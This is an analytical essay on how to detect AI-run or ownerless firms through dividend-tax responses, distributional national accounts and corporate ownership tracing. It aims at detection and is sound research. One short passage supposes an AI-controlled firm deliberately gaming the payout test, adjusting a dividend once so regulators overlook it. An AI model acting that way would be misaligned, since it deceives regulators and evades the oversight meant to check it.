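The tax cut applied only to dividends that individuals received outside retirement accounts. Firms whose largest institutional owner was a pension fund or another body that the cut didn't affect started paying dividends at almost the same rate as before. At other firms, that rate rose fivefold. There was no surge among Canadian companies, which had few American owners.

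Economy-wide figures would have been misleading. The share of listed companies that paid dividends began rising in late 2000, and Brandon Julio and David Ikenberry argued that the tax cut therefore couldn't explain the recovery. Chetty and Saez found that the early rise came from companies leaving the stock exchanges after the technology crash. Only 2% of the roughly 2,000 departing firms paid dividends, so the share of payers rose even though hardly any company had changed its policy. The number of payers didn't start to grow until 2003.

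The response depended heavily on what a firm's executives had to gain. An executive who owns many shares pays the dividend tax personally. One who holds stock options usually loses from a dividend, because it lowers the share price and option holders don't receive it. The table gives the annual percentage of non-paying firms that started paying dividends after the cut.

| Largest holding by any one executive | Lowest fifth of firms | Highest fifth of firms |
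|---|---|---|
| Shares | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Options that can't be used yet | 8.4% | 4.0% |

Chetty and Saez find a larger gap between the extremes when they combine executives' shares and options. After the reform, 1.6% of firms whose executives had few shares and many options started paying dividends, compared with 11.4% of firms whose executives had many shares and few options.

Powerful shareholders could partly make up for executives with weak incentives. Firms with neither strong executive incentives nor large institutional owners hardly responded, while firms with one of the two were six to ten times more likely to start paying dividends. A non-executive director who held over 5% of the shares also made a difference where institutions owned little of the firm. Large individual shareholders who weren't directors had no detectable effect, probably because the board sets the dividend.

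Firms with the highest expected earnings growth didn't respond to the 2003 tax cut at all. Chetty and Saez see this as encouraging, since money may have moved from slower-growing firms to better opportunities. But it makes self-expanding firms harder to detect, because they would probably be growing fast too, and you couldn't tell them from ordinary fast-growing firms by their lack of response.

### Payouts moved but investment didn't

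Yagan's *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (2015) used corporate tax returns from 1996 to 2008 to examine whether the 2003 dividend tax cut raised investment. As the Roosevelt Institute's *The 2003 Dividend Tax Cut Did Nothing to Help the Real Economy* (2015) explains, he needed a comparison group because investment was likely to rise anyway after the recession. He compared ordinary corporations with S-corporations, whose profits are reported on their owners' tax returns and so largely escape the dividend tax.

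He estimated that the cut had no effect on investment or employees' pay. The working-paper version of *Capital tax reform and the real economy* gives an upper bound of 0.08 for the elasticity, the percentage change in investment for each 1% change in what shareholders keep after tax. Shareholders taxed at the top rate kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cut, up from 65 cents. That is an increase of about 31%, so investment rose by at most about 2.5%.

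This result fits the new view better than the old one. It also means the test has to use payouts. Investment didn't change at owner-controlled firms after the dividend tax change, so finding no change in a firm's investment is almost no evidence about who controls it.

### Two French reforms

France provides the clearest evidence on owners who are undoubtedly in control. It raised the top tax rate on dividends from 36.5% to 40.2% in 2013 and cut it to 30% in 2018. In *Follow the money!*, Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2024) studied both changes using data that link companies' tax returns to the personal returns of their main shareholders.

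They compared two groups of firms. In the first, wealthy individuals with large stakes held at least half of the shares. Firms in the second had no large individual shareholder. Relative to the second group, the first cut its dividends by about 25% after the tax rise and increased them by about 38% after the tax cut. Investment didn't respond noticeably to either reform. Dividends from listed companies were very stable, and most of the change among unlisted firms came from those with one or two owners.

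The response was large enough to see in the national accounts. Dividends received by French households fell by €13.6 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, after the 2013 tax rise, and rose from €30.6 billion to €40.1 billion after the 2018 tax cut.

Most of the missing dividends stayed in the companies as cash or other financial assets. If the invented company from the first section cuts its dividend by a quarter, from 10 to 7.5, and keeps its investment at 14, its gross saving rises from 15 to 17.5 and its net lending from 1 to 3.5. In France, saving rose and payouts fell because the owners had control and were using their firms to shelter from tax, but an analyst who saw these changes might suspect that the owners were losing control.

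The standard new view doesn't fully explain this, because it predicts that a permanent tax change won't affect dividends. Owners may have expected the 2013 rise to be temporary, and those who waited until 2018 did keep 70 cents of each euro instead of about 60. But Bach and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the law had no expiry date and returned France to a system it had used for four decades before 2008. They propose that owners can benefit from the firm in some other, less heavily taxed way. An owner can leave wealth in the company and later sell or bequeath the company, or have it pay for things she would otherwise buy herself.

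After the 2013 rise, profits at the smaller firms gradually fell, which is consistent with owners charging more of their personal spending to the company. According to Bach and colleagues, Annette Alstadsæter, Wojciech Kopczuk and Kjetil Telle found a similar pattern in closely held firms in Norway, which introduced a shareholder tax in 2006, and also suspected that owners were using the firms for their personal benefit. A company that pays its owner nothing may therefore still be covering the owner's personal expenses.

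An earlier study of the 2013 rise, Boissel and Matray's *Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital* (2022), reached a different conclusion about investment. It reported that firms whose dividend tax rate had tripled cut dividends and used the cash to invest more. The article was retracted in July 2023, after four of the economists who wrote *Follow the money!* discovered that its code altered the graph of the effect on investment. In a comment with the same title, Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2023) also objected that a control for firm size was really a control for past investment. Without the alteration and that control, they found no clear evidence that investment had risen.

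In *Retraction*, Matray and Boissel accept that the code wrongly changed two coefficients by a factor of 1.8, and call the error unintentional. Matray still stands by the results. According to Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023), he said that retracting the paper wasn't his decision and that his critics might have a conflict of interest, because they had their own working paper on related reforms. Both teams found that firms cut their dividends, so the test doesn't depend on who is right about investment.

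Firms don't necessarily use retained money to expand. *Dividend Taxation and Firm Performance with Heterogeneous Payout Responses*, by Bilicka, Guceri and Koumanakos, studies a new dividend tax in Greece shortly before the global financial crisis. The firms affected earliest reduced their payouts significantly, and the average firm used the cash to repay debt.

### An AI system could respond too

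Suppose the family that wholly owns the AI-run shipping company from the first section asked the AI system to maximize what they receive after tax. The system would bring dividends forward before a tax rise and delay them before a tax cut, probably more promptly than a human finance director would. Even if the family had no way to overrule it, the company's payouts would look the same as if the family made every decision itself.

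So the test can at most detect whether a firm still serves its shareholders, not whether an AI controls it. Even a firm that doesn't serve them might respond to a tax cut. When the dividend tax falls, investors will pay more for shares in a company that pays dividends, so a self-expanding firm that wanted to sell shares might start paying a small dividend to attract buyers, much as it would pay interest on a loan. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare what the firm paid its shareholders over several years with what it raised from them.

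An AI-controlled firm could also pass the test deliberately. If regulators were known to treat unresponsive firms as suspicious, the AI system could avoid attention by changing one dividend when the tax changed and then going back to reinvesting everything.

The lack of a payout response also wouldn't show that an AI system was trying to keep a company's money for itself. Much of the 2003 response seems to have come from executives who had their own tax bills in mind. An AI system doesn't own shares or pay tax on dividends. If AI systems replaced the executives of a company with many small shareholders, the company might stop responding to tax changes just because nobody in charge would gain from them.

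### Most human-run firms don't respond

By mid-2004, about 10% of the listed American firms that hadn't been paying dividends had started. People ran virtually all of the other 90%, so an ordinary firm had about a 90% chance of not responding. A firm that ignored its shareholders would almost certainly not respond. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another, is therefore 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If we first thought that 1 firm in 100 ignored its shareholders, seeing a firm fail to respond would raise our estimate for that firm only to about 1.1%.

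A response would be more informative. Suppose 1% of the firms that ignored their shareholders started paying dividends in the same period for some other reason. A firm that started paying would then be ten times more likely to come from the ordinary group.

Many firms have good reasons not to respond. Some have profitable projects to fund, and others have little cash to spare. In France, firms in cash-rich industries responded more than three times as strongly as firms in cash-poor ones. A company owned by pension funds might have millions of human beneficiaries, but the funds don't pay the tax. Foreign shareholders may not pay it either, and neither may residents who hold their shares through offshore companies. Dividends from one company to another were exempt from the 2003 change, so an ordinary subsidiary would have had as little reason to respond as the two insurance brokers that own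 each other.

A controlling owner may also not respond to a tax cut if she has a small share of the profits. Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes but only 10% of the profits, and the dividend tax falls from 40% to 30%. On a dividend of 100, the cut saves the founder 1 and the other shareholders 9. If she enjoys running a large company, saving 1 may not persuade her to pay the dividend, even though a human is in control.

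The test could work better if researchers restricted it to firms that normally respond, such as cash-rich companies with one or two taxable owners. If 60% of these firms responded to a reform, a failure to respond would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. That is still weak evidence about any single firm, and choosing the firms requires the ownership information that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

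Researchers also can't run the test whenever they want, because they have to wait for a government to change its dividend tax, and years can pass between reforms. Many AI-run firms might be too young to have experienced one.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

A clear payout response is fairly good evidence that cash-flow rights still matter in a firm. Unlike an ownerless firm, such a firm has somebody who has a claim to the profits and pays tax on them, and whoever sets the dividend takes this into account.

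Whether a payout response shows that owners are in control depends on the firm. In a French company with a single owner who also manages it, the person who benefits from changing the dividend also decides to change it, so the response is evidence that the owner both benefits from the dividend and controls it. In a listed or AI-run company, the response shows only that the decision-maker was willing to act in the shareholders' interests. The shareholders might have been unable to force the change if the decision-maker had refused.

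A failure to respond is weak evidence about either right in a firm that researchers are seeing for the first time, but stronger evidence in a firm that used to respond. Suppose a family company cut its dividend after the 2013 tax rise and increased it after the 2018 tax cut, and the family later handed the company's decisions to an AI system. If the dividend didn't move after another reform, although the company had plenty of cash and the same taxable owners, a researcher would have good reason to investigate. The family might have decided to leave the money in the company for their children, but the researcher could ask them whether they had wanted a dividend and been unable to get one.

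## Do distributional accounts show which households own retained profits?

The researcher in the last example could question the family because she knew which family owned the company. Distributional national accounts seem to provide this information for the whole economy. They divide all of a country's income, including the profits that companies keep, among its households. If a growing part of those profits belonged to nobody, we might expect that part to be missing from households' recorded income.

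The idea of distributional accounts is older than modern national accounts. Chancel, Flores and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* that a writer named King divided England's income in 1688 among 26 social classes, from lords down to vagrants. Their manual explains the methods of the World Inequality Database, which aims to divide every country's income in a similar way, with figures that add up to the official totals. Piketty, Saez and Zucman write in *Distributional national accounts* that their US accounts "capture 100% of national income", so a dollar that no household owned would still have to be credited to some household.

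### How 100 of retained profit reaches households

Official household income includes dividends but leaves out most of the profit that companies keep. Distributional accounts add this profit, as if companies had paid it all to their owners. To do this, statisticians first work out what kind of shareholder has a claim to each part of the profit retained after tax.

| Shareholder | Retained profit | Who gets the credit |
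|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | 20 | Nobody in the country |
| Government | 5 | The government, and through it all residents |
| Pension funds and retirement accounts | 30 | People with pension savings |
| Nonprofits | 5 | All households |
| Households that own shares directly | 40 | Shareholders, by estimate |

The accounts exclude the foreigners' 20 because it is other countries' income, but they include residents' share of the profits that companies keep abroad. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, count what American companies' foreign affiliates reinvest as part of American retained earnings.

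A nonprofit such as a university may own shares, but no person has a claim to its endowment. In a comment also titled *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) compare the two American methods and explain that theirs allocates nonprofits' dividends and interest so that the distribution of income doesn't change. Auten and Splinter allocate half of this income equally per person. Both methods credit households with income that no household owns. This is fairly reasonable for a university, which exists to serve people, but it would be wrong for a company that serves nobody.

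Retained profits are the hardest to divide among households because American statisticians have no list of who owns which company. They estimate ownership from shareholders' tax returns, mainly the dividends and capital gains reported there, or from evidence on household wealth.

Suppose only two households own shares directly, and statisticians divide 40 of retained profit between them. The first household receives 30 in dividends and 10 in gains from selling shares, while the second receives 10 in dividends and 30 in gains. If the statisticians give dividends and gains equal weight, they assign 20 to each household. If they give dividends three quarters of the weight, they assign 25 to the first and 15 to the second.

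### What the two American teams disagree about

These choices are part of a large dispute over American inequality. Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe summarize the main results in *Measuring Income Inequality*. Piketty, Saez and Zucman find that the richest 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019, while Auten and Splinter find that it rose from 8% to 9%.

Only a small part of the disagreement concerns retained profits. The table covers C-corporations, the American companies that pay corporate tax themselves.

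| | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for directly owned shares | Half dividends, half capital gains averaged over time, corrected for the 400 richest people | Three quarters dividends, one quarter capital gains |
| Evidence for shares in pension plans | Pensions with assets behind them | Pensions with and without assets behind them |
| Retained profit credited to the top 1%, 1979 | 33% | 37% |
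| Retained profit credited to the top 1%, 2019 | 33% | 28% |

These retained profits came to 3.1% of national income in 2019, so moving five percent of them into or out of the top 1% changes that group's share of all income by only about 0.2 percentage points. The two teams' estimates of the top 1% share before tax that year were 19.0% and 13.8%, a gap of 5.2 points. Retained profits matter somewhat more for the trend, accounting for 0.4 points of the 3.8-point disagreement over how much the share rose after 1979.

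Piketty and colleagues object that dividends are a poor guide to who owns retained profits, since a company that pays out more keeps less. Their example is Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg, whose stakes earned about $16 billion in pre-tax profit in 2019. Because their companies paid no dividends and the five men sold few shares at a gain, Auten and Splinter's method credits them with almost none of the retained profit. This alone explains nearly half of the 0.2-point gap. Piketty, Saez and Zucman avoid the problem by using the Forbes list of the richest Americans, which draws on the stakes that company insiders must disclose.

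A self-expanding firm would create the same problem. It pays no dividend, so a method based on dividends would credit much of its profit to people who own shares in other companies, such as an electricity company. The Forbes correction, which helps when a firm has a famous founder, can't help when there is no owner to list.

The second objection concerns pensions. Many American government workers have been promised pensions that are not yet backed by assets. Auten and Splinter count these promises when they divide up the profits on shares held in pension plans. Piketty and colleagues object that this method would assign public school teachers in Illinois part of Alphabet's profit even if their pension system owned no shares.

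In a reply to earlier criticism, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter say that alternative assumptions change the top 1% share little. Piketty and colleagues call some of Auten and Splinter's other choices indefensible, but accept that people can legitimately disagree about retained profits, given the available data. Piketty and colleagues' method seems better for retained profits, because it can assign them to the owner of a company that pays no dividend. However, all these alternatives move profit from one household to another. The sensitivity tests show how much it matters which household is assigned the profit, and their results would be the same if part of the profit belonged to no household.

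### Why American retained profits shrank

Retained profits raise the top 1% share of income much less than they used to. When Auten and Splinter added them to the income reported on tax returns, the share rose by 2.3 percentage points in 1960, 1.8 in 1979 and 0.7 in 2019.

A large part of the change was in companies' legal form. In 1986 a tax reform cut the top personal tax rate from 50% to 28%, below the new corporate rate of 34%. Many companies then became S-corporations, whose profits are reported on their owners' tax returns. A family business that converted could retain the same profit as before, but that profit would no longer count toward C-corporations' retained earnings.

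S-corporations made 46% of domestic corporate profits in 2017, according to an official estimate that the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised. Piketty and colleagues note that individuals own all S-corporations, so researchers can use tax returns to trace a large part of American corporate profit to people. An ownerless firm would have to be a C-corporation or take some other form, so ownership data are missing for the companies a researcher would need to examine.

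### Households get the shares that nobody else reports

Distributional accounts estimate how much wealth different groups of households hold. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which go back to 1989, combine national totals for each type of asset with the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks American families every three years what they own. The European Central Bank's Distributional Wealth Accounts similarly combine national totals with a household survey for the euro area. Both can show what fraction of company shares the richest tenth of households hold, but neither links particular companies to particular households.

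The Federal Reserve calculates the value of shares held by American households largely as a residual. It starts with the value of all shares, subtracts the known or estimated holdings of foreigners, pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and other sectors, and assigns the remainder to households. This remainder also includes shares held by nonprofits and some hedge funds.

Suppose all shares are worth 1,000 and the other sectors hold 600, so the accounts assign the remaining 400 to households. If 30 of that 400 were shares in an ownerless firm, held by an entity that statisticians had not recorded, households' measured wealth would be 30 too high, and the accounts would still balance.

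The survey could provide a check because it asks families directly. Suppose their answers imply holdings of 340, but the subtraction gives 400. Statisticians can make the two agree by scaling up every family's shares by about 18%. The scaled figures are useful for studying inequality, but they no longer show the gap of 60 that someone looking for ownerless firms would want to examine.

Even so, the gap would be weak evidence. Nonprofits and hedge funds account for some of it, rich families may not answer the survey, and the owner of a private company may not know what it's worth. A gap that grew for years while the survey and the valuation methods stayed the same would deserve more attention.

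### When 10 of the 100 belongs to nobody

An example shows how large the standard method's error could be. Suppose households receive 900 in wages, dividends and other payments, and companies retain 100 in profit, of which an ownerless firm retains 10. There are no foreign, government or nonprofit shareholders. One rich household owns 60% of the shares that people hold, and everyone else owns 40%.

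The standard method credits the rich household with 60 in retained profits and everyone else with 40, but their companies earned them only 54 and 36. Measured household income is therefore 1,000, although people have a claim to only 990. The rich household's share of the retained profits credited to households is 60% in both cases, so statistics on the inequality of retained profits don't reveal the error either.

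An error of 1% would hardly matter. But suppose automation later reduces households' wages and dividends from 900 to 400, while retained profits rise from 100 to 600. The table compares an economy where people own every company with one where ownerless firms make 500 of the 600 in retained profits.

| | People own every company | Ownerless firms retain 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Official household income, without retained profits | 400 | 400 |
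| Household income in distributional accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income that people have a claim to | 1,000 | 500 |

The official measure falls by more than half in both economies, while the distributional measure stays the same. In the second economy, distributional accounts would show capital income replacing labor income and leaving households as well off as before. Tom Davidson's claim that capital income goes to the humans who own the capital may well be right, but distributional accounts aren't evidence for it, because it is one of their assumptions.

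The 2025 System of National Accounts encourages countries to publish household income, consumption, saving and wealth by group. These breakdowns divide the household sector's totals. Most retained profit is counted in the corporate sector instead, so on the income side the breakdowns correspond to the first row of the table. They avoid crediting households with an ownerless firm's profit, but they also leave out profits that belong to people.

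Publishing both measures side by side would at least show how much income households had been credited with but hadn't received. This difference is informative even when every company has an owner. For example, the founder of the data-center company from the first section would be credited with a large income every year without ever receiving a dividend. Alstadsæter, Jacob and colleagues (2016), in *Accounting for Business Income in Measuring Top Income Shares*, acknowledge that an owner can't necessarily spend retained earnings. They still count them, because they define income as what a person consumes plus any increase in what she could consume. That definition suits a founder who can order a dividend whenever she likes better than it suits a small shareholder in a company that will never pay one.

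### Matching profits to named owners

Norway keeps a register of who owns shares in its companies, so statisticians there can start from each company and look for its owners. Alstadsæter and colleagues assigned every firm's profit to its shareholders in the year it was earned. If a shareholder was a holding company, they traced its ownership until they reached a person.

The results differ greatly from those based on personal tax returns. By the conventional measure, which leaves out capital gains, the top 1% share of income fell from almost 14% in 2005 to less than 7% in 2006, when Norway began taxing dividends. It fell because companies owned by rich Norwegians had paid large dividends before the tax and then kept most of their profits, which don't appear on the owners' tax returns. With profits matched to owners, the top 1% share ranged from 8% to 17% over the period, and the top 0.1%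 share was more than double the conventional figure in some years.

Alstadsæter and colleagues also tested the American approach by dividing profits according to the capital income on people's tax returns and comparing the result with the register. They report that this worked poorly and gave the top groups significantly too little. Personal capital income didn't come close to following company profits, even after a delay. If the same is true in the United States, distributional accounts credit profits to many of the wrong people even where every company has a human owner.

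Rich people often own their companies indirectly, through other companies. Most of the increase in retained earnings at the top came through firms they owned this way. According to a summary by IESE, a business school, Norwegian companies increasingly paid dividends to holding companies instead of individuals after 2006, so an analyst who traced such a dividend could find only another company, not the household that owns it.

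Ring, Seim and Zucman (2026), in *Personal Holding Companies, Tax Progressivity, and Inequality*, linked firms to their owners in Sweden and Norway over twenty years and found that about half of the income of the top 0.1% stayed in personal holding companies. They define these as companies where five or fewer people own more than half the stock and more than 60% of the income comes from investments. Counting this income halves the difference between the Nordic countries and the United States in how much the top 1%'s income share rose from 1980 to 2020.

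Such a company could look ownerless from its accounts alone, so without the register, a researcher looking for ownerless firms in Scandinavia would mistakenly include many that belong to rich families.

Registers are becoming more useful for this work. *How Business Income Measures Affect Income Inequality and the Tax Burden* (Aaberge, Francesconi and colleagues, 2025) traces several layers of ownership across all Norwegian companies from 2001 to 2018. Researchers have also linked firms to their owners in France and the Netherlands. Piketty and colleagues say that C-corporations in the United States generally can't be linked to their shareholders, even with the government's internal data. They think a comprehensive shareholder registry would be the most important improvement to American inequality statistics.

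A register would show who has a claim to the profits but not who makes the decisions. In the first section's example of an AI-run shipping company, statisticians would correctly credit all the profit to the family that owns the company, and the entry would not mention the AI system.

### What an "unallocated" line would need

Statisticians could stop forcing the total to match and publish the profit they couldn't assign to anyone. Data on American partnerships give a rough idea of how large that amount might be. Partnerships are easier to trace than C-corporations because their profit goes onto their partners' tax returns. In a study of 2011 data that Piketty and colleagues cite, 68% of partnerships' ordinary business income went directly to individuals, and 11% went to partners the researchers couldn't identify.

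Michael Love later found that most of the unidentified partners were foreign corporations in tax havens. American pension funds, rich Americans or foreigners may own these corporations. When Piketty, Saez and Zucman divide partnerships' untaxed income, they assume that the part they can't see goes to the same kinds of people as the part they can. They also try giving 15% or 30% of it to people in proportion to broad financial wealth. All of their scenarios assign all of it to someone.

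Reporting unallocated income on its own line would be more honest, but most of that income would belong to people whose identities are hidden. Suppose ownerless firms received 0.1% of all partnership income, and all of it was counted as going to unidentified partners. It would make up less than 1% of those partners' income. If the unallocated total then doubled, the most likely explanation would be that more people had started using tax havens.

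The line therefore has to distinguish profit whose owner statisticians couldn't find from profit they have shown has no owner. Showing that profit has no owner is much harder. For the two insurance brokers that own each other, statisticians would need complete shareholder lists for both companies, and they would have to confirm that the lists were current and that nobody had a right to the profits through an option or contract. For a longer chain, they would need this for every company, including those in countries that don't publish shareholder lists. They would also need each company's profit, because a national total can't be matched to any owner.

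With that information, the accounts for 100 of retained profit might look like this:

| Result of tracing | Retained profit |
|---|---|
| Resident households, directly or through pensions | 70 |
| Identified foreign owners | 12 |
| Government and nonprofits | 5 |
| Owner not found | 12 |
| Complete records, no owner | 1 |

In this example, ownerless firms retain at least 1 and at most 13 of the 100. This range is wide but based on evidence, whereas the standard method would have given zero. Statisticians could narrow it by investigating the largest companies in the fourth row first. If the 12 in that row belong to a few dozen companies, a small team might be able to check them by hand in a few months, but if they belong to a million small companies, the range would probably stay wide for years.

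## Can corporate ownership chains be followed to actual people?

To fill in a table like that one with real figures, statisticians would have to find each company's shareholders, then the shareholders of any that are companies, and so on until they reached people. This often works. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) traces news websites to their owners with Orbis, a commercial database of companies and their shareholders around the world. In July 2020, the chain above cbsnews.com led to Sumner Redstone, who held 87.31% through his company National Amusements. Most of the rest led to the investor Mario Gabelli, and 0.14% stopped at another company.

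The percentages add up to 100, although CBS's parent company was publicly traded and had many small shareholders. *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) explains that when shares carry different rights, Orbis records votes rather than claims to profit. Redstone's figure is therefore a better guide to his power over the company than to his share of its earnings. Anyone tracing ownership has to choose whether to follow votes or claims to profit.

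### Following votes and following profits

In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) looked for a shareholder with more than 20% of the votes in each of the 20 largest listed companies in 27 rich economies. If that shareholder was a company, they looked for someone with more than 20% of its votes, and so on up the chain.

The choice of cutoff can change whether a company is classified as having a controlling owner. Peter Munk, who founded and ran the mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7% of the votes in a holding company called Horsham, which owned 16.3% of Barrick. Because Horsham's stake was below the cutoff, the rule classified Barrick as having no controlling owner, even though La Porta and colleagues thought Munk evidently controlled it. With a 10% cutoff, he counts as the controlling owner. His claim to Barrick's profits through Horsham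 was only about 1.2%, because he held 7.3% of Horsham's capital.

Integrated ownership measures the claim to profits. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes it as the cumulative flow of dividends from a company to an owner through every direct and indirect shareholding. Suppose a woman owns 20% of a factory directly, and also owns 60% of a holding company that has another 50% of the factory. Her integrated ownership of the factory is

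0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5

She has a claim to half the profits but commands 70% of the votes, because she decides how the holding company votes.

Real networks have far too many paths to list by hand. Researchers put every direct stake into a matrix W, with a row for each holder and a column for each company. Multiplying W by itself gives the stakes held through one intermediary, multiplying again gives those held through two, and the total is

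W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. A computer that can invert I − W therefore finds everyone's stake in everything at once. The inversion can fail, however, when companies own each other.

### Two companies that own each other

The two insurance brokers from the first section hold all of each other's shares. Call them A and B, and let a and b be the fractions of A and B that some person ultimately owns. She has no shares in either, so whatever she owns of A she must own through B, and the reverse:

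- a = b
- b = a

Any number solves these equations, so she could own none of the companies, 40% or all of them. I − W has no inverse, and no person appears in the data.

Now suppose she buys 1% of A, and B keeps the other 99%:

- a = 0.01 + 0.99b
- b = a

The only solution is a = b = 1, so the formula credits her with 100% of both companies. An ownerless pair could therefore appear to have a full owner after selling one person a single share. The 100% figure makes some sense, because nobody else ever takes money out. If A pays a dividend of 100, she receives 1 and B receives 99. B passes the 99 back to A, which pays it out again, and all of it eventually reaches her. But she would have to wait 69 rounds to receive half, and she couldn't make the directors pay even the first dividend, because B has 99% of the votes.

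Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, noticed this problem and called the result paradoxical. Their correction gives an outside shareholder only the part of the loop that her stake covers. If A and B each have revenue of 100 and control is proportional to shares, she gets 1% of 200, or 2, and no person gets the other 198. That seems much closer to the truth about who controls the two brokers. However, their general formula still requires that no group of companies wholly controls itself, which they call "a condition which is always fulfilled". For the original pair of brokers, that assumption rules out an ownerless firm before the calculation starts.

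Another solution is to give long paths less weight. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, multiply a stake by a number α, below 1, for every extra link in the chain. The woman's share of A is then

0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99α²)

This is 83% if α is 0.999, the value they mainly use, but 5% if α is 0.9. If no outside owner exists, their method reports whichever company has the largest stake, so it would name each broker as the other's ultimate controller. A researcher looking for ownerless firms would need the method to report no controller in such cases.

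People can lose control of companies that own each other even if they still hold some of the shares. Suppose A and B own 51% of each other, and people own the remaining 49% of both. Integrated ownership assigns all the profits to these people, since nobody else can take money out. But the companies can outvote them at both shareholder meetings, so a majority rule gives the people no control. Researchers have no standard way to settle such cases. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, sort the existing methods into six families and conclude that there is no unified framework yet.

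### Ordinary companies form loops too

Since 2016 British companies have had to report their "people with significant control", mainly anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes or can appoint most of the board. Polovnikov and colleagues analyzed the August 2021 register, which covered 4.2 million active companies. They found 517 companies in ownership loops, most of them in 219 pairs that held shares in each other. The loops surprised them because British law doesn't let a subsidiary be a member of its own holding company.

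The 517 companies had an average of 1.25 registered holders each, and each had at least one holder that was another company in the same loop. That leaves at most 131 holders from outside, so in at least 88 of these pairs, neither company had a registered holder except the other. These companies aren't necessarily ownerless, since several people with stakes of 25% or less could together own most of the shares without appearing in the register. Others may have filled in the form wrongly.

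The register also contained 282 entries in which a company was its own owner. Polovnikov and colleagues deleted these before their analysis, which is reasonable for studying ordinary ownership, but someone searching for ownerless firms would want to look at them first. The campaign group Global Witness separately counted 487 British companies that appeared to control themselves through circular structures.

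Loops are more common elsewhere. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) found structures built around companies that owned parts of each other in roughly two-thirds of the national ownership networks it examined, with the most in South Korea and Taiwan. In Germany in the mid-1990s, Allianz and Munich Reinsurance each owned 25% of the other. La Porta and colleagues were unsure how to classify Allianz, which arguably controlled its own controlling shareholder, and they counted it as widely held.

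The largest known loop contains much of the world's financial industry. Vitali and colleagues traced the owners and subsidiaries of 43,060 multinationals in the 2007 edition of Orbis. At the center they found about 1,300 companies that held roughly three-quarters of one another's shares. Within this group, 147 multinationals together had almost full control over themselves and nearly 40% of the control over the revenue of all the multinationals. Three-quarters of the central companies were financial intermediaries, such as banks and fund managers. They had human managers, and many were investing other people's savings. A search for large groups of companies that mostly own themselves would have flagged these companies in 2007, when AI could not have been the cause.

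### Where the trail stops

The table compares two studies that used a 20% threshold to identify controlling shareholders, with data about 17 years apart. The first column averages the results for 27 countries, while the second weights every firm equally.

| Who controls the firm? | La Porta and colleagues: 20 largest listed firms per country, about 1995 | Aminadav and Papaioannou: 26,843 listed firms in 85 countries, 2012 |
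|---|---|---|
| Nobody (widely held) | 36% | 54% |
| A family or individual | 30% | 16% |
| The state | 18% | 5% |
| A widely held company, bank or other group | 15% | 10% |
| A private company whose owner is unknown | – | about 15% |

Most of the cases in the first row have nothing to do with ownerless firms. Exxon, for example, was widely held because it had many shareholders, none of them big enough to control it. But both studies traced ownership to find out who controlled each company, so the tracing stopped where there was no large shareholder. A company would therefore also count as widely held if ten ownerless companies each held 10% of it.

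Aminadav and Papaioannou couldn't trace the ultimate controller in Orbis for 10,857 listed companies, nearly a quarter of those they started with. To get the last row down to 15%, they searched regulatory filings, government publications and local news sites for information on almost 7,000 unlisted companies further up the chains. The companies they still couldn't resolve were mostly small and made up only 3.6% of total market value. They think families probably control most of these. They also had to leave out firms from Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and several other offshore centers, where owners may be especially hard to find.

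The results depend somewhat on the method used to identify a controlling shareholder. An alternative method, the Shapley–Shubik index, measures how often a shareholder's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The two methods agreed on whether a listed firm had a controlling shareholder in 90.4% of cases.

Researchers often fill gaps in ownership data in ways that hide the unexplained stakes a search for ownerless firms would need to find. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017) tops up a company's recorded stakes when they total less than 100%. Polovnikov and colleagues scale up the registered holders' stakes, so a company's only registered holder is treated as owning all of it, even if other people own 70%. The Federal Reserve similarly assigns leftover shares to households.

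Polovnikov and colleagues also ran a rare test of how often tracing works. Companies with securities on American markets must list their subsidiaries in their annual reports, which gave the researchers 1,362 known links between a parent and a British subsidiary. For 355 of these, the British register contained no path between the two companies. Differences in how companies wrote their names probably explain some of the missing paths, and false reporting may explain others. Where a path existed, the method ranked the right parent first 96% of the time, but counting the missing paths as failures reduces this to about 71%. One subsidiary was separated from its parent by 11 intermediaries.

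The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, helps with the problem of names. A company that registers for a code also reports the parent companies that include it in their consolidated accounts, but the system doesn't name the people who own or control them. A company with no such parent can give a reason instead, such as that individuals control it or that it knows of no controlling person. A widely held company and an ownerless one could both truthfully give the second reason.

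### One British company in five names no person

*Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) found that 1.2 million of the 6.1 million entities in the British register had no individual owner on record. Of these, 93% had no record of any owner and the rest named only other companies. Some had broken the rules or made mistakes. Others legally named no individual because no shareholder held more than 25%. Many countries require such companies to name a senior manager instead, but Britain doesn't.

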